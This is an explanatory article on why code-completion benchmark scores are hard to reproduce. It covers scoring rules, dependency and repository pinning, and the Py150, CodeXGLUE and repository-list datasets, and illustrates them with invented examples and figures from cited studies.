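# Reproducible code-completion benchmarks: live repositories, file-level datasets and pinned dependency environments

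## What must stay fixed for a code-completion score to be repeated

Code completion means predicting a missing piece of a program from the code around it, as an editor does when it suggests code while a programmer types. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are collections of test items made from existing programs. The builders remove a few words or lines, a language model predicts them, and a script compares the prediction with the original code. Many of these programs come from GitHub, a code-sharing website, where their owners continue to edit them. The programs also depend on other people's software, which changes independently. A second team may therefore fail to reproduce a published score, even if it uses the same model and tries to follow the same instructions.

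### Building and scoring one item

In *CodeXGLUE*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) made 10,000 items from different files in the test portion of Py150, a collection of 150,000 Python source files. In each file they picked a random line with at least 15% of the file before it. The model receives the earlier text, called the context, and has to produce the rest of the line, called the target. Contexts averaged 489 tokens (a token is roughly a word, name or symbol) and targets between six and seven. One context ends with `for ind, (F_s_ind, feature) in`, and its target is `enumerate(zip(F_s, bebf_features)):`.

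Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Context Makes Better Code Language Models*, hide only the arguments of a function call, meaning the values between its brackets. In one version of the task, the model gets only the code before the gap, as if a developer were writing from top to bottom. In the other, it also gets the code after the gap, as if the developer were editing a finished file.

In an invented item of this kind, a project contains the line `page = fetch(address, timeout=30)`, which downloads a web page with a thirty-second time limit. The item hides everything between the parentheses, so the target is `address, timeout=30`.

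Exact match (EM) is 1 if the prediction is identical to the target and 0 otherwise, and a benchmark reports the average over all items. Edit similarity (ES) gives partial credit. *RepoCoder* (2023), a paper on completion across whole projects, defines it as

$$ES = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(\hat{Y}, Y)}{\max(|\hat{Y}|, |Y|)}$$

where $Y$ is the target, $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, the bars stand for length, and Lev is the Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

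Suppose the original code is `address, timeout=30` and the model writes `address, timeout=10`. EM is 0, and ES is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95, because one of the 19 characters is wrong. If the model instead writes `url=address, timeout=30`, the code does exactly what the original does, provided the function's first parameter is named `url`. EM is again 0, but the four extra characters lower ES to 1 − 4/23, or about 0.83, which is below the score for the wrong timeout.

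*Green AI* (2026), a study of the cost of completion with language models, acknowledges that these measures can look too strict, because correct code can differ from the original in naming. It uses them anyway, partly because a developer can often fix a nearly correct completion faster than write the code from scratch. The measures help repeatability because they need only two strings and a rule for comparing them.

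### Four things that can change between two runs

**The source files.** Programmers who work together keep a project in a repository, a folder of files with a record of its saved states. The most familiar program for managing that record is Git. Git's glossary describes a commit as "a single point in the Git history" and a branch as a line of development whose head moves forward as people add work. Somebody who downloads a repository by its address normally gets the newest commit on the main branch. A live repository is one that its owners can still edit, rename, make private or delete, so the same address can yield different files in March and in June, and the line with `fetch` may have moved or vanished.

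When benchmark items are chosen at random, a second team that follows the same procedure on identical files gets a different test, unless the first team publishes the finished items or everything needed to repeat the draw. Lu and colleagues selected their lines at random. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) describes a benchmark whose builders sampled statements at random and then cut each one at a random character.

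**Dependencies.** Most projects rely on packages, which are pieces of software that other people publish for reuse. Python programmers usually install them from a public index, PyPI, with a program called pip. A project tends to state its needs as a range, such as `>=1.0`, which accepts version 1.0 and anything later. If several versions fit, the installer should prefer the latest, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers*. The same specification strongly discourages exact version requirements in published packages because they get in the way of security fixes, and it reserves them mainly for repeatable deployments. A benchmark has to be repeatable, so it needs the exact version requirements that package owners are advised to avoid.

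Two projects on one computer may need incompatible versions of the same package. Python's *Virtual Environments and Packages* explains the usual remedy, a virtual environment, which is a self-contained directory with its own Python installation and packages. A virtual environment does not by itself keep package versions fixed over time, because the versions it contains depend on when somebody installed them.

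Analysis tools that supply the model's context must stay fixed. When a programmer clicks on a function's name and the editor jumps to its definition, a language server has usually found it. *What is LSP?*, an introduction to the protocol that connects editors to these servers, lists automatic completion, going to a definition and finding all references among their services. Benchmark builders can send the same queries and put the results into the model's context. Pei and colleagues print one such exchange for a two-line file that calls `torch.zeros(5)` from PyTorch. The query gives the file and the cursor position, and the response gives line 1547 of a file inside the installed copy of PyTorch.

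That response depends on the PyTorch version in the environment and on the server version, because a newer server may find a definition that an older one missed. These versions can also change which items are in the test. Pei and colleagues discard every call whose definition their server cannot locate, so a better server would give them a larger test.

**The scoring procedure.** An EM score depends on the rules for comparing the model's output with the target. Suppose the target is the whole line `page = fetch(address, timeout=30)`, and the model returns it with spaces around the last equals sign and a short comment at the end. A character-by-character comparison would mark this wrong. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hardware-description code, strips comments, trims whitespace and drops empty lines before comparing, which removes the comment but perhaps not the inner spaces. *CoRoVA*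 (2025) normalises the text so that whitespace does not affect the result. *SynMOE* (2026) compares token by token, which would ignore the spaces if the tokens are those of the programming language. *CARET* (2026) compares only the first generated line that is not a comment, so anything the model writes after that line does not affect the score.

All of these rules are reasonable, and each produces a score labelled EM. *CARET* reran the competing methods with the same input budget, output limits and post-processing instead of copying published scores, which seems the only safe way to compare them. Text preparation also matters. Lu and colleagues delete comments and replace every string of more than 15 characters with an empty one, which makes the task easier because the model never has to reproduce a long error message.

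### When a library renames a parameter

The invented project's requirements include `fetchlib>=1.0`, where `fetchlib` is the library that supplies `fetch`. A comment above the hidden arguments mentions a limit of thirty seconds. The benchmark queries a language server for the definition of `fetch` and adds the result to the context. Between two runs of the benchmark, the project stays the same, but the library's maintainers release version 2.0, which renames the parameter `timeout` to `max_wait`.

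| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Project's own files | unchanged | unchanged |
| Installed library | `fetchlib` 1.0 | `fetchlib` 2.0 |
| Definition in the context | `def fetch(url, timeout=5):` | `def fetch(url, max_wait=5):` |
| Hidden target | `address, timeout=30` | `address, timeout=30` |
| Sensible prediction | `address, timeout=30` | `address, max_wait=30` |
| EM | 1 | 0 |
| ES | 1 | 0.65 |

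The second prediction is what a competent programmer would write with version 2.0 installed, but it scores zero because the target still dates from version 1.0. A benchmark that runs the completed program has the reverse problem. In the second environment, `fetch` no longer has a parameter named `timeout`, so `timeout=30` makes Python stop with an error. The programmer's original line therefore fails, and so does a model that reproduces it exactly.

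A minority of benchmark items, though not a negligible one, would be exposed to changes between library versions. *VersiCode* (2024) notes that these changes usually add, remove or rename classes, functions and parameters. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tracked the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy over 29 versions and found that between 33% and 71% of them, depending on the library, had appeared, disappeared or changed their signature (the list of parameters a function accepts). That range overstates the danger to a typical benchmark item, because the team chose these libraries partly for how fast they evolve. Among the functions in LibEvoBench's items from real projects, stable ones outnumber changing ones by roughly five to one.

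Models follow the function definition in their context. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, collected 17 cases from five well-known Python projects in which a commit had changed a function's signature. They asked two models to complete a call to the function and varied only the signature in the context. Given the current signature, neither model wrote the outdated call. Given the old one, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote it in 15 of the 17 cases and gpt-4.1-mini in 13. With no signature, each model got only one of the 17 right, but neither wrote an outdated call, so the old signature was causing the outdated calls and not merely failing to help. With both signatures in the context, the outdated call came back in about a quarter of the cases.

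This reverses the invented example, with a context too old for its target instead of too new. The match is not perfect. There were only seventeen cases, and the changes added or removed arguments rather than renaming them. The functions belonged to the projects themselves, not to outside libraries. The prompt also told the models to use the retrieved code, so Weng and colleagues call the result an upper bound. Both models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

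Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5, and saw no measurable gain from telling them which version to write for. Adding the right documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The gain came from the text of the definition, so that text must stay fixed.

Some benchmarks are deliberately sensitive to library versions. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) presents VersionExec, a benchmark whose tasks all rely on library functions that were renamed, removed or given new behaviour between two versions. Its builders ran GPT-5.4 to check that the retained tasks are sensitive to the change of version. In an ordinary completion benchmark, the version is not under study and simply depends on when the libraries were installed.

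### Degrees of pinning

Pinning means fixing exactly which version or copy of something a benchmark uses. It comes in degrees:

1. A web address fixes where to look for a project and leaves free everything its owners may do there, including deleting it.
2. A commit hash, a long identifier that Git computes from the contents and history of a commit, fixes every file the project had at that moment and leaves free the packages it will install and whether anyone still hosts the commit.
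3. Exact version numbers, such as `fetchlib==1.0`, fix which release of each listed package the installer requests and leave free the actual file that the index sends back under that number.
4. File hashes fix the bytes of each package, because the installer rejects a download whose fingerprint differs, and leave free whether the file is still there to download.
5. A stored copy fixes both the contents and their availability and leaves free the machine on which somebody will use them.

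The degrees run from least to most strict, but a later degree does not always include the earlier ones. A commit hash covers the project's own code, while version numbers and file hashes cover the packages, so the invented benchmark needs both. Pinning `fetchlib==1.0` would have prevented the problem in the table, but not a change in results caused by an edit to the project. Owners can attach a readable tag such as "1.3.1" to any commit, so the Python Packaging User Guide calls for a reference by tag to include the commit hash too. The hash is stronger because, according to Git's glossary, an object takes its name from its contents and "cannot be changed" under that name.

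pip's *Repeatable Installs* goes through the degrees that concern packages. Exact version numbers help only if the list is complete. Packages have dependencies of their own, and a handwritten list of the ones a project mentions directly leaves the rest to float; the command `pip freeze` writes down everything installed. Version numbers also rest on trust that the index will not swap a file without giving it a new number. PyPI prevents such swaps, though other indexes may not. File hashes remove the need for that trust, but they are no use once the file is gone. For that pip offers the "wheelhouse", a single archive of all the packages in ready-to-install form, which works even when the index is unreachable. Its weak point is that it holds compiled code, and compiled code typically runs only on the operating system and type of processor it was made for. Container images narrow this last gap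 by storing the surrounding system files as well.

*LibEvoBench* fixes both the repository commit and the library version. Cipollone and colleagues looked for repositories whose requirements file names one exact version of the library, copied each repository at the matching commit, and ran their code analyser against that same version. PyEnvs, the dataset of Pei and colleagues, goes further and keeps projects together with their installed dependencies.

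The same five degrees apply to language servers and scoring scripts. A benchmark that stores every source file but doesn't specify which language server to install has pinned its data at the fifth degree but left its tools unpinned. Similarly, a formula for EM or ES in a paper pins the scoring less firmly than a script at a known commit, because the formula seldom specifies how to treat comments and spaces.

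### Rerunning a test and testing on fresh code

Fixing the items, packages, tools and scoring lets a second team run the same test. If the score still differs, the difference must come from the model or from how a team ran it, for instance with a setting that makes its output partly random.

Testing on new code shows whether a result holds beyond the original benchmark, which is a separate question from whether the original score can be repeated. New items from new projects can reveal that a model is reciting files it saw during training, or that a method suits only one set of projects. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* did something similar by adding 999 statements from 93 repositories to an existing benchmark, RepoEval. A different score on the new statements would not show that the old score was wrong, because the new statements may be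 harder or easier.

Pinning does not prevent memorisation and probably makes it worse, since a fixed public test has more time to end up in training data. A benchmark made of live repositories does renew itself, but by an unknown amount and on no fixed schedule. When its score changes, nobody can tell whether the cause was unfamiliar code, a renamed library parameter, or the loss of a third of the repositories. A team that wants both repeatable scores and results on new code can keep one pinned set and publish each fresh set as a new, dated and equally pinned release.

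## Py150: 150,000 files kept without their projects

A team at ETH Zurich pinned Py150 simply by copying 150,000 Python files from GitHub and keeping the copies. *Probabilistic Model for Code with Decision Trees* (Raychev, Bielik and Vechev, 2016) introduced a method that learns from existing programs how to predict parts of new ones, and Py150 supplied the Python programs. It is a file-level dataset, so each entry is a single source file without the rest of its project.

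ETH Zurich's dataset page lists the selection rules. The team took repositories with permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache, and left out forks (copies of other people's repositories). It removed duplicate files and tried to remove obfuscated ones (code deliberately made hard to read). Each remaining file had to parse with the Python 2.7 parser and produce a syntax tree of at most 30,000 nodes. The team then set aside 100,000 files for training and 50,000 for evaluation.

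### Source code stored as a tree

A syntax tree breaks a program down into its grammatical parts. The 2016 method predicts nodes of this tree instead of characters, so ETH Zurich distributes the trees as well as the text. Its page illustrates the format with a program of two lines:

```python
x = 7
print x+1
```

The stored version is a list of nodes in JSON, a common text format for data. The entry for the first line of the program is `{"type":"Assign","children":[2,3]}`, where the numbers are positions in the list. Set out as a table, the whole list is:

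| Position | Type | Value | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Module | | 1, 4 |
| 1 | Assign | | 2, 3 |
| 2 | NameStore | x | |
| 3 | Num | 7 | |
| 4 | Print | | 5 |
| 5 | BinOpAdd | | 6, 7 |
| 6 | NameLoad | x | |
| 7 | Num | 1 | |

Node 0 is the program, and its children are the assignment and the print statement. In a completion item at this level, a model might receive nodes 0 to 6 and have to predict node 7, first its type (a number) and then its value (1).

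The second line of the example is valid only in Python 2, because Python 3 requires brackets after `print`. Rebuilding the trees therefore needs Python 2.7 and the parsing script, which comes with the dataset. Most users can download the finished trees instead.

### What the archive fixes

The source archive contains the files, the lists that assign them to training and evaluation, and a list of the repositories with the commits the team used. Everyone who downloads it gets the same text, even if the owners have since changed or deleted their projects. ETH Zurich could therefore publish a command for replicating one of its results, an accuracy of 76.1% in predicting the type of the next node. The command names the training file and the evaluation file.

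The rest of each project is less well preserved. For a neighbouring file outside the collection, the archive contains only the repository's name and revision, which can be used to find the file as long as GitHub still serves that commit. The archive does not include the installed packages. It also lacks the usual list of requirements, which is a plain text file, because it keeps only Python source.

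The effect shows in a short invented file, which downloads a page and saves it:

```python
import os
from fetchlib import fetch
from settings import ADDRESS

def save(folder):
    path = os.path.join(folder, "page.html")
    page = fetch(ADDRESS, timeout=30)
    with open(path, "w") as out:
        out.write(page.text)
```

| Name | Where its definition is | Can an analyser find it from this file alone? |
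|---|---|---|
| `folder`, `path`, `page` | this file | yes |
| `os.path.join`, `open` | Python itself | yes, with a suitable Python installed |
| `ADDRESS` | `settings.py`, elsewhere in the project | no |
| `fetch` | the package `fetchlib` | no |
| `text` | the class of object that `fetch` returns, also in `fetchlib` | no |

The analyser can trace `page` to the call to `fetch`, but it cannot determine what `fetch` returns. An editor therefore could not suggest `text` after the programmer types `page.`, and a benchmark builder could not add the definition of `fetch` to a model's context. A language model might still predict `text` if its training data included similar code.

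### Analysing the files anyway

*Serenity* (Zhao, Srinivas and colleagues, 2023) tries to produce useful analysis of such files without analysing the libraries they import. It is a static analyser, meaning that it examines a program without running it. When a file imports a package, Serenity creates an empty placeholder with the package's name. Calling a function on the placeholder produces another placeholder, labelled with the route that led to it. In the invented file, Serenity would record that `page` came from `fetch` in `fetchlib`. It would not determine whether `page` has a field called `text`, because reading any field of a placeholder returns the same placeholder.

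Serenity processed 147,288 of the 150,000 files. To check its coverage, Zhao and colleagues used an ordinary Python parser to list all the function calls in those files, then looked for them in Serenity's output. They found 67.36% of the calls, or 58.77% if the recorded position in the file also had to match. Many of the missing calls were to Python built-ins that Serenity does not model, such as `repr`. A small fraction were in code that looked dead, especially in files from larger applications, probably because the callers were in other files.

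A call to a library counts as found even though Serenity has no information about the function except its name. The 67% is therefore not the share of calls whose definitions are available, and the remaining third does not measure the effect of missing dependencies.

The analysis helped with completion. Zhao and colleagues trained CuBERT, a language model for Python, to predict the name of the function at a call. Given only the preceding text, the model was right 62% of the time. When they also supplied the earlier expressions that fed data into the call, accuracy rose to 69%. In one of their examples from Py150, the line that creates the object is too far above the call to fit in the model's input, and the analysis adds that line to the input. The comparison slightly favours the analysis, though, because the combined input could be 1,024 tokens long and the plain text only 512.

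### Projects on both sides of the split

The division into 100,000 and 50,000 files does not take into account which project a file came from. According to *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on unfamiliar kinds of data, the files come from 8,421 repositories, about 18 each. If files were assigned at random, a project with 18 files would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up entirely on one side. A model tested on Py150 has therefore usually trained on other files from the same project, with the same variable names, helper functions and coding habits.

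*WILDS* measured how much accuracy drops when a model completes code from repositories it was not trained on. It split the files again, this time by repository. One test set has 20,000 files from repositories that also appear in training, and the other has 39,974 files from repositories that do not. *WILDS* trained CodeGPT, a small code model from CodeXGLUE, to predict one token at a time. On the names of classes and methods, the model scored 75.4% in familiar repositories and 67.9% in new ones. On all tokens the gap was smaller, 74.5% against 69.6%, because brackets and keywords are the same everywhere. The gap on names matters more in practice, since the developer studies that *WILDS* cites found that people mostly use completion for such names.

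Whether the original split is unfair depends on the intended use. If a company trains a model on its own code and then uses it on the same projects, a split by file imitates this fairly well. If the model will be used on projects that were not in its training data, the score is too high. Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*, were considering the second use when they rejected the official split as biased. They split the files by GitHub username instead, which keeps each owner's repositories together, and removed duplicates. PyEnvs, the dataset that stores projects with their packages, separates training and test data by project and by dependency.

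### Near-duplicates

ETH Zurich removed duplicate files, but many copies differ in a comment, some spacing or a few lines. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for these by comparing the names and literal values (numbers and strings) in each pair of files. Overlap was the number of these items found in both files divided by the number found in at least one. Two files counted as duplicates if their overlap was above 80% when each distinct item was counted once and above 70% when repetitions were included.

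He checked 126,000 files from Py150, leaving out very short ones, and found that 6.6% were duplicates. Only one of the ten code collections in his study had a lower share.

His formula gives the effect on an average score. Let $D$ be the dataset with all its copies and $X$ the distinct files in it, and let $c_i$ be the number of times that file $x_i$ occurs. The reported average $\hat f$ is then

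$$\hat f = (1-d)\,\bar f + d\,\beta, \qquad d = \frac{|D|-|X|}{|D|}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i (c_i-1)\,f(x_i)}{|D|-|X|}$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the score on one file, $\bar f$ the average over distinct files, and $\beta$ the average over the surplus copies. Suppose a model scores 60% on distinct files and 90% on the surplus copies. With $d$ = 0.066, the reported score is 0.934 × 60 + 0.066 × 90, or about 62%.

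Copies within the test set only give some files too much weight. Copies split between the training and test sets are worse, because the model was trained on the answer. Allamanis expected 8.0% of test files to have a near-copy in the training set if 60% of files were used for training and 40% for testing. This is higher than 6.6% because $d$ leaves out one file from every group of copies, whereas any file in a group can land in the test set while another is in the training set. Py150's official split puts two thirds of the files into training, so the true share is probably a little above 8%.

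Allamanis measured how much duplicates raise completion scores on a JavaScript collection from the same ETH Zurich team, but not on Py150. He expected 24.1% of the JavaScript test files to have a near-copy in training. Removing the duplicates from the test set lowered a simple neural model's accuracy from 55.1% to 49.1% overall, and from 17.7% to 8.6% on identifiers, the names that programmers choose. If the effect were proportional to the share of duplicated test files, scores on Py150 would fall by about two percentage points overall and three on identifiers. This rough guess may be too low for modern models, since Allamanis also found that larger models gained more from duplicates.

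Even so, shared projects look like a bigger problem than copied files. The two effects overlap, because copies are often in the same project and *WILDS* describes no search for near-duplicates. But a gap of 7.5 points is hard to explain with copies that make up 8% of the files.

### The redistributable subset

Kanade, Maniatis and colleagues at Google (2020) needed a version of Py150 that other people could legally redistribute. They call it ETH Py150 Open in *Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code*, the paper that introduced CuBERT. It has 74,749 training files, 8,302 validation files (for adjusting a model during development) and 41,457 test files, for a total of 124,508, or 83% of the original.

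Some of the other 25,492 files were dropped because their repositories no longer appeared on public GitHub, and others because their project's licence was unsuitable, mixed or wrongly applied. Kanade and colleagues also removed duplicates using Allamanis's method. If they removed every surplus copy he had counted, duplicates would account for about 8,300 of the files and the other reasons for about 17,000.

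The missing files cannot be divided any further by cause, because the published manifest lists only the path and licence of each file that remains. The missing 17% is not the rate at which repositories disappear over four years. A later dataset, released in 2021 as a list of repositories, provides better evidence of that rate.

The manifest contains no code, so its users still have to download the original archive and pick out the listed files. Its permitted licences include the GPL, which requires derived software to carry the same licence. ETH Zurich's rules should have excluded GPL projects, so either the first check missed some or their owners changed the licence later.

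At least four divisions of the corpus are now in circulation:

| Version | Files | How it separates training from test |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2016 | 100,000 training, 50,000 test | by file |
| Py150 Open, 2020 | 74,749 training, 8,302 validation, 41,457 test | by file, following the original |
| *WILDS* | 79,866 training, 39,974 test from new repositories, 20,000 test from familiar ones, and two validation sets | by repository, except for the familiar test set |
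| Chirkova and Troshin | 60% training, 6.7% validation, 33.3% test | by GitHub username |

A paper that reports an accuracy "on Py150" without naming the version leaves a later team to guess among them.

### CodeXGLUE's ten thousand lines

The best-known completion test made from these files is CodeXGLUE's set of 10,000 unfinished lines. Lu and colleagues published the items themselves, so nobody has to repeat their random draw. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "code_x_glue_cc_code_completion_line"* describes a table with an identifier, the input and the correct answer for each item. The card labels the whole set "train", so a user could train a model on the test by mistake.

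Lu and colleagues reported results for five models. The weakest, an LSTM (an older type of neural network), restored 17.9% of the lines exactly, with an edit similarity of 50.1%. The best, a version of CodeGPT that started from the general language model GPT-2, restored 39.7% exactly, with an edit similarity of 69.8%. CodeGPT was trained on CodeSearchNet, another collection of GitHub code. According to *WILDS*, that collection overlaps with Py150, so CodeGPT's training data may have included some of the test projects.

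The same source files can be used to build different tests. Wang, Shen and colleagues had already made a different test from the same corpus in *Towards Full-line Code Completion with Neural Language Models* (2020). Their models had to predict the whole next line, whereas CodeXGLUE usually supplies its beginning. They used almost every line of a file in turn, skipping import statements and targets of more than 100 tokens, and replaced every string with the same marker. Their best model got 8.9% of the lines exactly right. It was much smaller than CodeGPT, so the difference in scores provides little evidence about either the models or the tests.

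They also calculate edit similarity differently, dividing the number of edits by the combined length of the two strings instead of the length of the longer one. Writing `timeout=10` for `timeout=30` in `address, timeout=30` then scores 0.97 instead of 0.95. Two equally long strings with no characters in common score 0.5 instead of 0, so the best model's 54% is a weaker result than it would be under the other formula.

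CodeXGLUE's maintainers updated its completion data after release, on 30 July 2021, according to a note in *Code Completion (token level)*. They normalised literals to keep out sensitive information, which was sensible because source files sometimes contain passwords. But scores reported under the same benchmark name in the spring and autumn of 2021 may come from different text.

### Why file-level data remains useful

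Py150 is small enough for a university to keep on a spare disk. The archive of source files takes up 190 MB and the syntax trees 527 MB, while the 10,000 CodeXGLUE items are an 8 MB download. Running the test requires only a model and a script for comparing strings, so nobody has to install thousands of packages, start a language server or find an operating system that still runs old software. A copy will therefore be as usable in twenty years as it is now.

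Because the list of files is fixed and public, the builders of a new model can also keep those files out of its training data. Kanade and colleagues did this for CuBERT by removing everything that closely resembled a file in Py150 Open, which reduced their collection from 16.2 million to 14.3 million files. *NoEsis* (2025), a study of adapting models without exposing private data, uses Py150 partly because the builders of its starting model had removed the dataset from the pre-training code. Py150 has been on the public internet for ten years, so it is a poor test of how a model handles new code unless the model's builders excluded it from training.

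*NoEsis* also describes Py150 as 150,000 repositories, about 18 times the actual number. The mistake is easy to make because the dataset keeps the files without their projects.

Most recent uses of Py150 have little to do with comparing completion tools. It is one of eight tasks in TRACE, a benchmark for continual learning, in which researchers train a model on one task after another and check how much it forgets. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) and *SAE-FD* (2026) both use 5,000 training and 500 test examples per task. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026) also cites the TRACE protocol but uses 1,000 training examples, so the set-up again differs under the same name. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026) uses the files as ordinary Python code to train a component that estimates how long a missing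 passage is.

Researchers measuring how well a model completes code in a real project tend to use benchmarks other than Py150. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which presents a family of code models, tests completion on CrossCodeEval, RepoEval and a set of short standalone problems. *AlignCoder* (2026) uses CrossCodeEval and RepoEval. It could hardly have used Py150, because its method finds relevant code in a project's other files and Py150 doesn't include them.

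## A 2021 completion dataset released as a list of GitHub repositories

Users of Py150 download the files themselves. Svyatkovskiy, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Neural Code Completion*, released only a list of web addresses, from which other teams have to collect the code on their own. (The paper went online in 2020, but Pei and colleagues date it, and so the dataset, to 2021.)

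The team, mostly from Microsoft, wanted a completion model small and fast enough to run inside an editor. It took the 2,700 Python repositories with the most stars on GitHub and removed duplicate files with a tool by Allamanis, a co-author. That left 255,000 files with 7.4 million places to test a completion, or about 94 files per repository and 29 completions per file. The team split the data by file, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so the scores describe completion in projects the model saw during training, as they do for the original Py150.

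### What the team released

The description of the data links to a list of the repositories' GitHub addresses but gives no commit hashes, download date or package versions. The best clue to the download date is that the paper cites a website the team visited in March 2020. The list is a gist, a short file hosted on GitHub under Allamanis's account, and he can still edit it.

A list of repositories also does not show which files were in the test set. Even a team with perfect copies of all 2,700 projects would have to split the files again, unless it obtained the original split some other way. A new split does little harm if the team trains its own model, but if it tests the original model, that model will have trained on about 60% of the files in the new test set.

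A decent argument for releasing only addresses is that a list can include any public repository, whatever its licence. Redistributing the code requires permission under every project's licence, and some of the 2,700 popular projects probably have licences that don't allow this.

### How an analyser determines the possible answers

The dataset covers one kind of completion, the name of a method or field that follows a dot. In the paper's main example, a programmer uses jax, a machine-learning library, to create two arrays and then begins this line:

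```python
array_inner_product = array1.
```

A static analyser determines that `array1` is a jax array and lists the names that can follow the dot, such as `all`, `argmax`, `clip`, `conj` and `dot`. The team's model ranks these names by probability, using the 80 tokens before the cursor, whereas editors used to list them alphabetically. Here `dot` should come first because the variable's name suggests an inner product.

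The model gives each candidate $s_k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(s_k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum runs only over names the analyser has listed. Suppose the list contains `dot` with a score of 3, `conj` and `clip` with 1 each, and `choose` with 0. The probability of `dot` is then 0.76. If a later version of jax adds an array method called `inner` and the model scores it at 3.5, `dot` drops to second place with a probability of 0.34.

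The team measures Recall@k, the share of items whose correct answer is among the first k suggestions, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position. In the invented case, Recall@1 falls from 1 to 0 and the reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5, even though neither the programmer's file nor the model has changed. Recall@5 stays at 1.

Other changes would be more serious. If jax removed `dot`, the correct answer would no longer be on the list. The team found its items by running PTVS, the analyser in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, and keeping the places where it would offer a suggestion. If jax were not installed, PTVS might fail to determine what `array1` is, and the item would then not exist. The figure of 7.4 million therefore depends on the version of PTVS and the packages it could find, as well as on the source files.

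The list of candidates accounts for much of the model's accuracy. A model of about 50 MB that chose from a fixed vocabulary put the right name first in 55.9% of cases, while a similar model that ranked the analyser's candidates did so in 68.8%. The difference was larger for libraries excluded from training. On code using pyspark, one of these libraries, the fixed-vocabulary model had an MRR of 0.01. Shuffling the analyser's list at random gave 0.49, and the best trained model reached only 0.56. The trained model contributed more on jax, where it scored 0.54 against 0.25 for the random order.

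Svyatkovskiy and colleagues could not test their method on existing datasets, partly because they could not run the necessary analysis on them. When they trained with randomly chosen wrong answers instead of the analyser's candidates, Recall@5 fell from 89.9% to 85.5%. A team that starts from their list of repositories has to get the analysis running on 2,700 projects.

Pei and colleagues raise this objection and add that the repositories are "not write-protected and can change over time". They conclude that the dataset is difficult to reproduce. They were introducing a rival dataset and do not report how much this one had changed, but both points are correct. The setup problem would remain even if no repository had changed.

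### How a list of addresses goes stale

A recorded commit hash would solve some of the problems with the list, but not all of them.

| Change | What a second team finds | Would a recorded commit hash help? |
|---|---|---|
| New commits | Newer files at the same address | Yes, it identifies the old version, which is still in the project's history |
| Rewritten history | A history that may lack the original commit | Partly: the team would notice the loss, but might be unable to download the commit |
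| Renaming | The project under another name, or a different project at the old address | Partly: it confirms that a project is the right one, but does not locate it |
| Deletion, or a switch to private | Nothing | Only for looking up the commit in an archive |
| Licence change | Different terms of use | Partly: it fixes the licence text that came with the old version |
| New star ranking | A different top 2,700 | No need, because the published list already fixes the selection |

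New commits are by far the most common of these changes, and recording a commit hash for each repository solves that problem completely. The team could have done this by adding one column to its list.

Rewritten history is less familiar. Git allows owners to alter or delete old commits and then overwrite the public copy with a force-push. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) examined 111 million archived repositories and found altered histories in 1.22 million, or 1.1%. Some owners were removing passwords or private keys, and others were changing a licence retroactively. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) reconstructed 166.7 million force-pushes in 19.9 million repositories from a public log of GitHub activity, but gaps in that log can look like force-pushes. Many of the real ones presumably affected temporary working branches, which a benchmark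 built from main branches would never use. The 1.1% is probably closer to the risk for a benchmark, although an archive that visits a repository only occasionally will miss some changes.

Renamed repositories are often recoverable. When a download failed, *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) checked on GitHub whether the repository had been renamed, archived or removed from public view, and retried the renamed ones at their new addresses. Counting every failed download as a deletion will overstate the number of repositories lost.

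### How quickly code disappears

None of the studies below checked the 2,700 addresses, and the files missing from Py150's later subset cannot be used to estimate deletions. The available measurements come from other kinds of code.

Courtès, Sample and colleagues (2024), in *Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, studied Guix, a tool that installs software from source and stores the expected hash of each source. In January 2024 they tried to download every source used in five past Guix releases from its original location. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*, checked links to the code and data behind papers published at four leading software-engineering conferences from 2017 to 2022.

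| Population | Size | Missing or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Guix package sources, about one year old | 20,184 | 3.6% |
| Guix package sources, about five years old | 8,794 | 8.5% |
| Research artefacts, all years | 1,487 | 9.4% (dead links only) |
| Research artefacts from 2017 | 178 | 29.8% (dead links only) |

96.4% of the Guix sources were still available unaltered after one year and 91.5% after five. Most of the others were missing. Altered files made up 1% of all sources after five years.

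The 29.8% mostly reflects where researchers kept their files. In 2017, more than half of the artefacts were on personal or institutional websites or temporary drives such as Dropbox. Across all years, 32.6% of links to temporary drives were dead, compared with 6.4% of links to GitHub and 7.1% of links to archiving services such as Zenodo. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that virtually all the GitHub repositories tied to publications were still available in 2021.

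At the other extreme, *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* reports that one in seven repositories in one group of its sample were no longer reachable. Popular projects should disappear less often, since they have many users and often several maintainers. If the 2,700 repositories disappeared at the same rate as GitHub research artefacts, about 170 would be gone, though this is a guess and may well be too high.

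Code can also change while its link still works. Liu and colleagues found that 55% to 62% of the GitHub artefacts they checked, depending on the conference, had been updated after the conference. So edits are a much bigger problem than deletions for a list that doesn't specify commits. The Guix figures understate this problem because they cover particular versions of each package, whereas a repository address alone leads to the newest code.

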